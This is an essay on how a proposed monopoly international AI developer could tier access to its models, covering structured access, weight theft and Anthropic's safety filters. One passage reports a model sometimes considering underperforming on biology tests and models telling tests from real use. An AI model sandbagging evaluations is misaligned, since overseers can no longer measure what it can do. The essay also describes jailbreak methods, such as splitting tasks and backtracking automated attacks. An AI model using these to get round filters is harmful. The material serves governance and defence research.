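# Tiered access to the AI models of a sole international developer: what states, firms, researchers and the public could each receive

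## Why a sole AI developer would need access rules

A sole AI developer is a proposed international body that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI models above an agreed limit. Writers on AI governance have proposed several versions since 2023, mostly because they fear that competing companies will build systems nobody can control. No government has created such a body, so the only evidence about it is published plans. The plans concentrate on how to stop everyone else from building advanced AI. They contain much less about who may use the body's models and how, a question that arises as soon as it has built something useful.

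The developer could use tiered access, sorting its users into classes, or tiers, and giving everyone in a tier the same form of access, capabilities and limits. A schoolteacher, a hospital network and a finance ministry might each have different access to the same model.

### What the developer has to share

An AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output, such as an answer or a piece of software. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a long list of numbers set during training. The developer trains the model by running enormous amounts of data through it and making many small adjustments to the weights to improve the outputs. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic.

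Inference means running a trained model to get answers or actions. One answer needs only a tiny fraction of the computing that training needed, but millions of users together need a great deal. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but far more could afford to run one if they had the weights.

Getting the weights means copying a file. Anyone with a usable copy can run the model on their own machines and change it by fine-tuning, which is brief further training on new examples. Alternatively, the developer can keep the weights and offer access through an application programming interface (API). The user's software sends a request over a network, and the developer's computers run the model and send back the answer. Allowing controlled use of a model without handing over a copy is called structured access.

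The two arrangements differ most in which safeguards apply. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are built into the weights. On its own computers, the developer also runs filters that scan requests and answers, and monitoring that lets staff notice a suspicious customer and close the account. All of these safeguards apply to an API user. Someone with a copy of the weights runs the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on models whose developers publish the weights, adds that nobody can recall such a model after its release.

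### The MAGIC proposal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, October 2023) sets out an unusually explicit plan for a sole developer. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, loosely meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. States would sign a treaty banning training runs above a set amount of computing, with a suggested limit of 10^24 FLOP, everywhere except in one facility. Enforcement would start with cloud companies, which rent computing to almost all AI firms and already track the size of the jobs they host. Later, members would also monitor AI chips, and would withhold chips, designs and chipmaking equipment from states that stayed out or cheated. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would continue as before.

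The facility would be run more like a weapons laboratory than a software company. Its specialised hardware would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and could go to prison for leaking secrets. Researchers would first try to build models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, that they could prove safe. MAGIC would then move slowly to stronger models, and would pause development if researchers could not produce the proof.

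Hausenloy and colleagues expected that members would first receive scientific results in return for giving up their own programmes. These results would be similar to those of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. MAGIC would check that a result posed no safety risk and then release it to every signatory, since sharing information with one more recipient costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come later, and the economic gains from them would need to be shared fairly among the members.

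Any state could join the treaty and its ban, but only selected experts would work on the most advanced systems. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted even research findings vetted before they reached scientists in member countries. They had good reason, since a technique that gets the same ability out of a smaller and safer model might also let others make the largest existing models much more powerful.

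The argument for equal sharing does not apply to a general-purpose model. Giving a protein structure to every member costs almost nothing, and reviewers can check it for danger once, before release. A general-purpose model uses chips and electricity for each answer, so one member's use leaves less capacity for the others. Reviewers also cannot check all its outputs in advance, because the outputs depend on what people ask. Someone therefore has to decide who may use the model, how much, and for what.

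Hausenloy and colleagues describe member states deploying the systems but do not specify whether a member would hold a copy of the weights or connect to MAGIC's computers, whether a company or a university could apply for access, or what a state outside the treaty might receive. They come closest in a footnote on a "compute bank", which would give outsiders remote use of computing power but not of the models. A companion report, *Taking control* (2023), calls for "strict access policies", but lists them with closed-off facilities and clearances as measures for the institution's security.

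Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC paper, went on to direct ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, would prevent superintelligence for 20 years and build an international system of oversight to keep the ban stable. The plan includes a laboratory, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). In the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti said the signatories would receive the benefits of GUARD's work once GUARD had proved them safe. The interviewer, Gus Docker, asked whether a country like Nigeria could count on that, since much of the work could be used for harm as well as good. Miotti agreed that this was difficult. He said a more powerful AlphaFold would not harm anyone by itself, but people could misuse it to help design new pathogens. Some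 of GUARD's work might therefore go only to the governments of participating countries.

That makes two tiers, one open and one for governments. The plan does not yet cover firms, researchers, prices or quantities. A commenter on its published summary suggested that GUARD sell API subscriptions, as companies do. Other designs go further, including the "Intelsat for AGI" plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*.

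### What changes when there is only one supplier

AI companies already restrict their strongest models, and losing access already harms customers. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) describes how European organisations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access to a model with advanced cyber abilities in June 2026, and how Europe then lost it. A customer in that position still has alternatives. Another company may sell a similar model. According to *Beyond the Binary*, models with published weights are closing the gap with closed ones. Governments could also build their own models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could feasibly produce frontier models.

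A treaty modelled on MAGIC would outlaw all of these fallbacks above the training limit. Each refusal would therefore matter more than in a competitive market, where those refused by one developer can try another. A would-be attacker whom the sole developer turned away could not buy the same help elsewhere, which is much of the point of having a monopoly, but neither could a hospital turned away by mistake.

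The sole developer's lead would last only as long as the limit on everyone else's computing keeps their models well behind its own. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If better algorithms accounted for all of that fall, a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP would after two years produce what had once taken 10^25, and after four years what had taken 10^26. Cheaper chips probably account for part of it, and they don't increase the number of operations the limit allows, so the lead would shrink more slowly than this, but it would still shrink. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed lowering the limit over time for this reason. Unless the members do that, outsiders will catch up with whatever the developer is withholding, and the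 case for withholding it will weaken.

Unlike hospitals, states can refuse to sign the treaty or withdraw from it, so the terms of access can affect whether they take part in the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that the moratorium becomes more effective as more states join, and they think economic benefits and greater safety would be reason enough to join, even for states excluded from the research. Ho and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that an international collaborative could offer its safe technology to states that accept strict regulation or limits on military AI. If states join partly to get access, a stingy or arbitrary access policy gives them a reason to leave and train their own models.

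A ban that set up no international developer would raise a smaller version of the problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes to halt dangerous advances while people keep the safe AI applications they already have. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the agreement's monitoring body could still authorise special training runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. But no institution would have a general-purpose model better than anything others could obtain, whereas MAGIC would if it worked.

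#### The leaked copy

The monopoly also depends on the developer holding the only copies of its models. Someone who stole a model file would need only enough chips to run it, and would not have to repeat the training, which the treaty forbids and inspectors could hope to detect. Fine-tuning the stolen model to remove its refusals takes little computing and would probably fall far below any limit on training. The developer would still be the only one building the next model, but it would no longer have exclusive control of the stolen one, and its access rules for that model would no longer hold.

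MAGIC relies on isolation for its defence, but computers with no outside connection cannot serve an API to outside users. To give those users access to a model, the developer has to put the weights on machines that can receive requests, however narrow the channel. Ho and colleagues note that attackers may try to copy weights from the systems that serve users. They also mention imitation, in which someone collects a model's answers and trains another model to reproduce them. Anyone with an account could do this without stealing the weights.

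A developer could avoid most of this by never giving outsiders access to the model. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* includes this option for very high-risk AI, which states would allow to be developed and used only inside an international joint laboratory. Outsiders would then receive only results. This is the safest policy against theft, but it gives up most of a general-purpose model's value, which comes from people using it on problems its makers never thought of.

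#### Delay without rivals

Competing companies have reason to release models early. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that connecting a system to the internet and giving it more computing power makes it both more capable and easier to sell, so competition favours unsafe systems over cautious ones. A sole developer could spend another six months testing a model without losing customers to a rival. This is probably the arrangement's greatest safety advantage.

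A company that holds back a useful model out of excessive caution, or because small customers are a nuisance, loses sales. If the sole developer did the same, most of the loss would fall on the people waiting for access, who might never learn what they had missed. Member states could still complain, since they fund the body, but the states with the most say may not be the ones with the most to gain from wider use. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, raises a related concern about today's market, that a small group increasingly decides who may use frontier models and treats the matter as one of national security. A monopoly would make that group even smaller. Written access rules would have to provide some of the discipline that competition provides now.

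### Two tests for an access tier

A tier is worth having if it both keeps dangerous capabilities from those who would misuse them and gives its users benefits they could not otherwise get.

Whether an access tier protects people and whether it is useful both depend on what people could do without it. If a legal model below the training limit already explains how to carry out some attack, removing the explanation from the sole developer's model protects hardly anyone. If a smaller model translates documents just as well, a public tier that offers little besides translation is harmless but nearly pointless. As the smaller models improve, a tier that is both protective and useful one year may need redesigning the next.

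If the developer of a protein-design model, like the stronger AlphaFold in Miotti's example, publishes only finished, vetted results, a misuser gains little. But a laboratory working on a neglected disease benefits only if those results include the protein it needs. Supervised use over an API lets the laboratory ask its own questions, though protection against misuse then depends on the quality of the supervision. Handing over the weights helps an honest laboratory most, but anyone who steals or borrows the copy can use the model without restriction.

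The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, reached similar principles for existing biological AI tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends setting tiers by the tool's risk and the type of access, and balancing security against equitable access. It also treats an API with proper oversight as a way to reach more users. The comparison is limited because NTI was writing about specialised tools. A general-purpose model may combine biological knowledge with programming and much else, so its developer has to set limits within a single product.

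The two tests conflict most sharply over defensive work. Ho and colleagues want advanced AI to help repair security holes in critical infrastructure, but they concede that a system good enough for this may pose an exceptional risk of misuse. A model that can find the weak point in a power company's software can help an intruder as well as an engineer. Withholding that ability from everyone would leave the engineer with whatever smaller models can offer, so the developer has to tell engineers from intruders, and it will sometimes get this wrong.

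Access alone would not meet the second test either. Ho and colleagues warn that the obstacles facing poorer societies go well beyond access. People also need reliable networks, training, and local businesses that can build on the technology. Without these, a state with generous access could gain almost nothing from it, and it is unclear whether an international AI body is well suited to providing them.

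## Choosing the forms of access

Access to a model can mean typing questions into a web page or keeping the weights on one's own machines. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) call each such arrangement an access style, and the set of styles a developer offers to different groups an access regime. In their example, a government safety institute gets the weights, trusted researchers can fine-tune the model over an API, and the public gets a chat window. A sole developer would have to draw up a similar regime, and would need to know what each style gives the recipient.

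### Eight forms of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six options for developers: keep a system closed, release it in stages, host it behind an interface, offer an API, let people download it, or publish everything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a similar list but leaves out staged release, which is a matter of timing, and adds fine-tuning through an API. Both lists describe what AI laboratories already do. A sole developer might also share only results, as the MAGIC plan expects at first, or put a copy of the model in a guarded building in a member state. That makes at least eight forms, ordered here roughly by how much they give away.

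| Form | What the user can do | What the developer sees | What it can still prevent | Can it undo the grant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished products | Use a result that staff made with the model, such as a protein structure | The request, and the result before release | All direct use of the model; release of unsafe results | Future results, yes; published ones, no |
| Chat | Ask questions in the developer's own application | Every message and answer | Forbidden requests, excessive use | Yes, by closing the account |
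| API | Build the model into other software | Every request and answer, though not always the person behind it | The same, plus unapproved applications | Yes, but the user's software stops working |
| API with tools and agents | Let the model search, run code and act on other systems over many steps | The model's steps, but not all their effects | Particular tools, risky actions, long unattended runs | Access, yes; completed actions, often not |
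| Fine-tuning through the developer | Adapt the model with the user's own examples | The examples and all later use | Harmful training data; use of a version that fails safety tests | Yes, by deleting the adapted version |
| Sight of internal workings | Study the numbers the model computes as it works | The analyses that users run | Export of enough detail to rebuild the model | Access, yes; knowledge, no |
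| Copy in a sealed facility | Run the model locally and keep data in the country | Whatever logs and inspections the agreement allows | Copying and alteration, while the seals hold | Only if it can disable the copy and no other exists |
| Free copy of the weights | Anything the user's chips allow, including removing refusals | Nothing | Nothing by technical means | No |

The order of these forms is approximate. A researcher who studies the model's internal workings learns more about it than a firm running agents, but the firm's agents can do more damage in a short time. The largest change comes with the sealed facility, because from that form onward someone other than the developer maintains the machines that run the model.

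Some developers have tried a compromise that belongs in the bottom row, giving downloadable weights only to people they approve. Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to academics and others it approved case by case, but according to *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), the weights leaked a week later. Solaiman thinks such restrictions are still a useful barrier, but the developer can't tell whether an approved user has passed the weights on.

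A release can also include more than the weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes downloadable models from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the training data and code. A sole developer would have a special reason to withhold the data and code, since they would make it easier for a state to break the treaty by repeating the training.

### Shevlane's structured access

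The idea behind most of the middle rows comes from Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford. In *Structured Access* (2022), he argued that a developer has to both restrict how people use a system and stop them from getting round the restriction by modifying the system or building their own version.

A developer can build the restrictions, which Shevlane calls use controls, into the model or into the procedure for getting access to it. A developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from the training data, or it could leave the model alone and turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. The second method is much more precise, because a textbook publisher could still use the model's medical knowledge.

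Neither method works once the user has an ordinary copy of the model, because the user can retrain it on medical text or pass it to someone the developer would have refused. So Shevlane adds controls on modification and reproduction. The developer keeps the weights and training code secret, defends its servers, and limits the number of queries to make the model harder to imitate.

Shevlane compares hosting an AI model to the work of laboratories that print DNA to order. These laboratories screen each order for dangerous sequences and send the customer the DNA but not the printer. Hosting similarly lets a developer give people use of a model without giving them a file they could copy.

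A developer could publish a model file with the dangerous part missing, but a similar attempt by Microsoft researchers did not separate good uses from bad ones. Their chatbot, DialoGPT, sometimes gave offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. As Shevlane points out, users either could not generate any text or found substitute code online and had a complete working model.

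A developer can also try to protect a copy that runs on the user's hardware. Shevlane lists experimental methods, such as making the model fail if anyone alters its weights, or encrypting it so it works only with a secret key. He considers such protection difficult, which is a reason for caution about the sealed facility.

Hosting doesn't stop all misuse either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. A filter that reads one request at a time will miss this, but the developer has all the requests and can look for the pattern.

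### Harms that controls on users don't prevent

Structured access protects well against misuse by users but much less against misuse by the developer, whose staff hold the weights, set the rules and can read the logs. If officials at the sole developer used its model to spy on a member state's trade negotiators, none of the controls above would stop them. Hosting might help them, since the negotiators' questions to the model would be stored on the developer's computers.

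Shevlane anticipates the complaint that his scheme centralises power. He replies in part that giving everyone a copy does not spread power in the way people assume, because each user gains the freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it. He also doubts that the weak gain most from open access, and gives the example of handcuffs, which help the police no matter how many other people own a pair. Seger and colleagues similarly distinguish wide use of AI from shared control over it, and note that a public with control might vote to restrict use.

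A small state that receives its own copy of a model gains no influence over the developer, but the developer can no longer cut it off, which may be what the state cares about most.

Shevlane also replies that someone other than the developer, such as a regulator or a neutral third party, can make the access decisions. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) likewise puts regulating bodies in charge of the tiers. This can work for a company, because a government has authority over it. An international developer would answer only to its member states, which would also be its customers. Shevlane suggests that a developer could deny access to governments that want AI for political repression, but this would be hard for a developer that those governments help to run. The founding treaty would therefore have to separate the people who decide on access from those who operate the model,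 and give outsiders a way to inspect both.

Access rules also leave a gap around harm caused by the model itself. A model that pursues goals its makers did not intend could do damage without a malicious user, even if it runs inside the developer's own building and has no outside users. Hosting lets the developer shut the model down or correct it for everyone at once, but it does not reveal that something is wrong. Even the finished-products form requires staff to run the model, so someone must still decide whether it is safe to run, however strict the access rules are.

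The form of access matters more once the model can act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends sandboxing autonomous agents, or confining them so that they cannot, for example, post to the internet or edit a computer's files. But some jobs require those actions, and a developer that gives the model tools for them has to judge the model's reliability as well as the customer's honesty.

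### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI ran an early experiment in cautious release in 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote coherent paragraphs of text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is the company's own account. OpenAI had trained four versions and feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It published the smallest, with 124 million weights, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It released the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November.

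OpenAI used the time to monitor public forums where people organised disinformation and harassment, while four academic partners studied questions such as how readers respond to machine-written text and how extremists might exploit the model. The partners received the model under a legal agreement, used it through a secure interface, or both. OpenAI found people discussing misuse, most of whom lacked the skill to carry it out, but no direct misuse in the places it could see. It admitted that it could not observe state-backed groups nearly as well.

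While OpenAI was still holding back the largest version of GPT-2, a student in Munich reproduced the model but decided against publishing the result. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that building one was feasible. OpenAI conceded that by then withholding the largest version gave little protection, because a motivated group could build its own.

The episode is weak evidence that staging prevents harm, because GPT-2 may have been too limited to be worth misusing. Shevlane does not count the staged release as structured access, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it.

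A sole developer could gain more from staged release than OpenAI did with GPT-2. Under a treaty that worked, nobody else could legally repeat a training run above the limit, so each stage would give the developer more time than OpenAI had. The developer could also expand the form of access in stages, instead of the size of the model. OpenAI could not take back a GPT-2 model after releasing it, but a developer that starts with chat, moves to an API and adds tools later can go back a step when something goes wrong. Kembery and Reed suggest a trial of this sort, in a closely monitored API, when the evidence about a group of users is unclear.

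### Preferring grants that can be reversed

Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects structured access to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time people can see a technology's effects, they can no longer undo them. If a developer hosts its model and learns of a problem that no test revealed, it can often undo the effects by withdrawing the model or narrowing what it does.

The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily the developer can correct them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. If the developer hosts a model that turns out to be harmless, it has only delayed some benefits, but it cannot undo the release of a model that turns out to be dangerous. So when the developer is unsure, it should start with a form of access it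 can withdraw, unless the delay itself would do serious harm.

Companies already withdraw hosted models routinely. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page warns that preview models may be withdrawn with as little as two weeks' notice, and that safety or compliance concerns may force it to retire other models early too. Withdrawing a model stops future requests but doesn't retrieve answers that users have already saved, so a developer has to block any answer it fears, such as a recipe for a weapon, before a user receives it.

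This flexibility makes access less predictable for users. In *Beyond Release* (2025), Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues point out that a model behind an API can change without notice, while a model on local hardware stays the same. A clinic that has tested one version may not want it silently replaced, even by a better one. Kembery and Reed propose that developers commit in advance to the conditions for extending or withdrawing each form of access, and consider how to reduce the burden on users who lose it. A monopoly has even more reason to do both.

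Reversibility is also worth less when others can soon offer the same capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best model with published weights 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December 2026. In that market, a company that keeps its weights secret delays free access to similar abilities by about three months. An enforced limit on training should make the gap much longer. Keeping weights secret would then achieve more, but it would also leave some people without access for longer.

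### The case for openness

Openness has substantial benefits as well as dangers. Tse and colleagues describe the benefits in full, although one of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, develops open models and so has an interest in the conclusion. When a developer publishes weights, outsiders can check its claims without asking permission, and researchers can examine parts of the model that an ordinary API hides. Local developers can adapt the model to a language or profession that the original developer neglected. Users can run it without an internet connection or keep sensitive records on site.

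Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), also the work of an advocate, gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. In another example, East African farmers diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model small enough to run on a phone with no signal.

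A developer could provide several of these benefits without releasing the weights. It could, for instance, fine-tune a hosted model for a neglected language, or run outside researchers' analyses and send them the results. Scrutiny is harder to provide this way, because an auditor who needs the developer's permission may hesitate to embarrass it, and the developer may prefer auditors who are reluctant to criticize it.

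Every hosted form of access leaves users dependent on the supplier, which is the best argument for openness under a monopoly. According to the software company Tessl, OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning platform in stages and will end new jobs for existing customers by January 2027, reasoning that newer models follow instructions well enough without fine-tuning. Customers who disagree can turn to a competitor. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which users bring their own data and training goals and the company runs the machines. If the sole developer made the same decision as OpenAI, nobody could offer a substitute for its strongest model.

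A free copy of a model gives its users less freedom in practice than in principle, though. In Mozilla's survey of developers, projects with open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than projects with closed ones. Respondents complained most often about the cost of computing (27%), and 24% named maintenance and updates.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. A sole developer could therefore publish its older models once legal models from outside the project had caught up with them and keeping them secret protected little. *Beyond the Binary* supports a similar tiered policy, in which developers release weights where they can do so safely and otherwise wait. Such a policy would not give anyone an independent copy of the newest model, so it leaves the argument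 about dependence unanswered for that model.

### Working through one request

A hypothetical health ministry has nurses who work in a language that few models write well. It wants a model that answers the nurses' questions from the national treatment guidelines and turns their spoken notes into records. Some of its clinics have no reliable internet connection.

Finished products would cover part of this. The developer could translate the guidelines once, and local doctors could check them. But a nurse with an unusual patient may have a question that the translated guidelines don't answer. A chat account would let the nurse ask it, and would give the ministry an inexpensive way to see how well the model handles the language. The account would not connect to the ministry's records, and each nurse would have to paste in the right guideline.

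With an API, the ministry's own software can find the relevant guideline and send it along with the question, a technique called retrieval. If the model already writes the language competently, this is probably enough. Language coverage depends more on training than on openness. *Beyond Release*, by Solaiman and colleagues, lists eight languages for one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, and around seventy for another, DeepSeek v3. It might therefore be best to ask the developer to include more text in the ministry's language in the next training run.

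Retrieval sometimes fails when the material is missing from the training data. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports on C3 AI, a software company whose in-house programming system does not appear in public data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of the company's coding tests. Agents and tools raised this to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes, a long wait during a patient's appointment. A rare language may present a similar problem, though the comparison is loose. For the ministry, tools that let the model change records or book appointments would add risk without making it better at the language.

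Fine-tuning through the developer addresses the language directly. The ministry sends example conversations, the developer checks them and trains an adapted version, and the nurses use it over the same API. The ministry and the developer then both need to test the model again. According to Lorica, Thomson Reuters found that light fine-tuning improved performance on the targeted tasks but made other abilities worse. Tse and colleagues warn that even harmless training examples can weaken a model's refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that chatbots may behave more harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data, so testing the safeguards in English would not be enough.

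The ministry has no use for the model's internal workings. It might have a case for a sealed copy if national law forbids patient records from leaving the country, but it should first see whether removing names and other identifying details would satisfy the law. A free copy would give it the most independence but would be expensive to run. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running the largest Llama 3.1 model locally required at least $200,000 of chips, or $300,000 at full precision, before servers and maintenance.

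The ministry therefore needs only API access with retrieval, or fine-tuning through the developer if the API fails a fair test. For the test, the ministry could write several hundred typical questions, have local clinicians mark the answers, and request the next form of access only if the current one falls short.

Clinics without an internet connection can't use a large model in the capital, whether the ministry or the developer owns the copy. They would do better with a small model that runs on a phone or laptop, like the one the cassava farmers use. The sole developer could train it for this one job, check it for dangerous abilities and hand it over as a finished product.

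## Setting what the public may use

Anyone can use the general tier, so the developer knows almost nothing about its users. A few will want to do harm, and the developer has to choose one set of limits for everybody. Companies face this choice before each major release. In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published an unusually full account of how it made one such choice. A sole developer would have the same technical problem, but no rivals to compare itself with.

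### Testing for dangerous abilities

The developer first has to find out what the model could do for a malicious user if it had no safeguards. Testers often use a version trained to help with any request, because testing a model that refuses would mostly measure its refusals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released in June, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. In one trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model while three had only the internet, and the model gave significant help. In another, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered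 crop disease. Two of the three teams with a generalist biologist beat all three teams with a specialist, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. Anthropic concluded that the model should count as over the lower threshold but fell short of the higher one, though it said the second judgement was much less clear than for earlier models.

Six teams is a small sample, and the tests have a more serious weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability. Anthropic found that its all-helpful version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on biology tasks, though it thought this had little effect on its conclusions. A developer should therefore treat a narrow pass as a fail. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies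 did roughly this in 2025, when they added safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

Someone must also be responsible for the thresholds. At Anthropic one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final decision. RUSI objects that a US executive order of June 2026 sets its threshold for early government access in secret, and asks what recourse people have when a tier excludes them. A sole developer could partly address these concerns by publishing its thresholds before it tests a model, which would make them harder to adjust to suit the results.

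### Comparing with what people already have

Releasing an ability that anyone can already get elsewhere adds little danger. In Anthropic's tests without safeguards, Mythos 5 reproduced 83.8% of a set of known software flaws from short descriptions, against 78.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, a model already on general sale. When asked to turn crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The public already had most of the first ability but very little of the second, so restricting the building of attacks would protect people far more than restricting the finding of flaws.

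The comparison soon goes out of date. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that the new model found flaws in 78.7% of trials on open-source software, and the publicly available Opus 5 in 79.4%. Anthropic now lets all Fable users look for flaws in source code. It still blocks them from building attacks, a task at which Mythos 5.1 remained far ahead of Opus 5, scoring 98.0% to 52.4% on the Firefox test.

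Nobody else could legally train a model nearly as capable as the sole developer's, so the strongest models already available to the public would usually be its own. If it compared each new model only with the last, every step could look small while the total danger grew. It should compare new models with what outsiders can build under the training limit, and with what people can find online without AI help. Older models that it still hosts are a poor baseline because it can withdraw them.

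### Four possible decisions

With these results, the developer can release the full model, release it with safeguards, offer the public a weaker model, or wait. Releasing the full model without safeguards makes sense when the tests find no serious ability beyond what people already have.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model of this class, only to a small group that defends critical software, because it did not think any existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a public version followed less than three months later.

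When that version, Fable 5, came out on 9 June, Anthropic still had no filter that could separate dangerous biology requests from ordinary ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company could have held back the whole model for weeks or months while it built one. It instead released the model with almost all biology blocked. In August a better filter cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%, which made the model available for everyday health questions and much clinical work, but virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

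So the four decisions can apply to subjects as well as to whole models. Programmers got the new model in June, while people with questions about their blood tests got the weaker one until August. For those two months, nurses like those in the health ministry example would have had a model that worked well for nearly everyone except them. That is a real disadvantage, but holding the new model back would not have helped the nurses any sooner, and everyone else would have had to wait too.

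### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and the same price, and Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from both. They differ in the filters around the model and in who may use it.

Anthropic offers Fable 5 to the public with filters on certain subjects. The launch announcement lists three: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means imitating a model from its answers. The system card adds a fourth, work on building frontier AI. When a filter fires in Anthropic's own applications, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Software that connects through the API gets a refusal unless its developer has turned on this substitution.

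Vetted organisations that defend critical software received Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme that would lift the biology and chemistry filters for selected biologists but keep the cybersecurity filters. A trusted user therefore receives a model with only the filters for their line of work removed.

This approach would let a sole developer train and test one model, create tiers by changing the filters, and correct mistakes without retraining. The filters against distillation and frontier AI work would matter even more to it than to Anthropic, because they protect the limit on everyone else's training. But the public version is only as safe as its filters, and anyone who stole the weights would have Mythos 5, whichever product they had been using. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining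 access to the unprotected biological abilities.

### How well the safeguards hold

A filter can stop a request before it reaches the model, and the model itself is trained to refuse harmful requests that get through. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with plainly harmful requests in seven languages, and 96.94% of its responses over the API were harmless. Standing instructions in the Claude application raised this to 98.51%, which halved the failures. The same instructions raised the rate of wrongful refusals of sensitive but acceptable requests from about 0.01% to 0.49%. Almost every improvement in safeguards increases wrongful refusals in this way, and the developer should publish the rates of both harmless responses and wrongful refusals.

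*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two generations of Anthropic's filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 2025 version checked requests and answers separately. It refused 0.38% of real traffic and increased computing by 23%, and attackers learned to make the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. The newer version reads each answer together with the request that produced it. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial.

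Part of the saving comes from using two filters in sequence. In one version, the first filter uses about a third as much compute as the second, reads every request and passes on the most suspicious 10%. If the second filter uses 1 unit of compute per request, the pair uses an average of 1/3 + 1/10, or about 0.43 units. Many false alarms from the first filter are acceptable because it only refers requests to the second and doesn't block them itself.

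To test the safeguards, Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round them. Testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on a filter that read both halves together, roughly half the rate. They spent 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that draws detailed answers to every test question. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

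Fable 5's cybersecurity filters cover a much wider range of requests, and their results are strong but more mixed. An automated attacker, allowed 400 turns and able to backtrack whenever a filter blocked it, completed 5% of its tasks on Fable 5 and 57% on Opus 4.8. A public contest drew about 100,000 attempts on a similar set of filters and produced two narrow jailbreaks, but participants, unlike real attackers, could not automate their attacks or backtrack after a block. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, got answers to single questions about attacks within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several harmful steps in a row, though not a complete long task.

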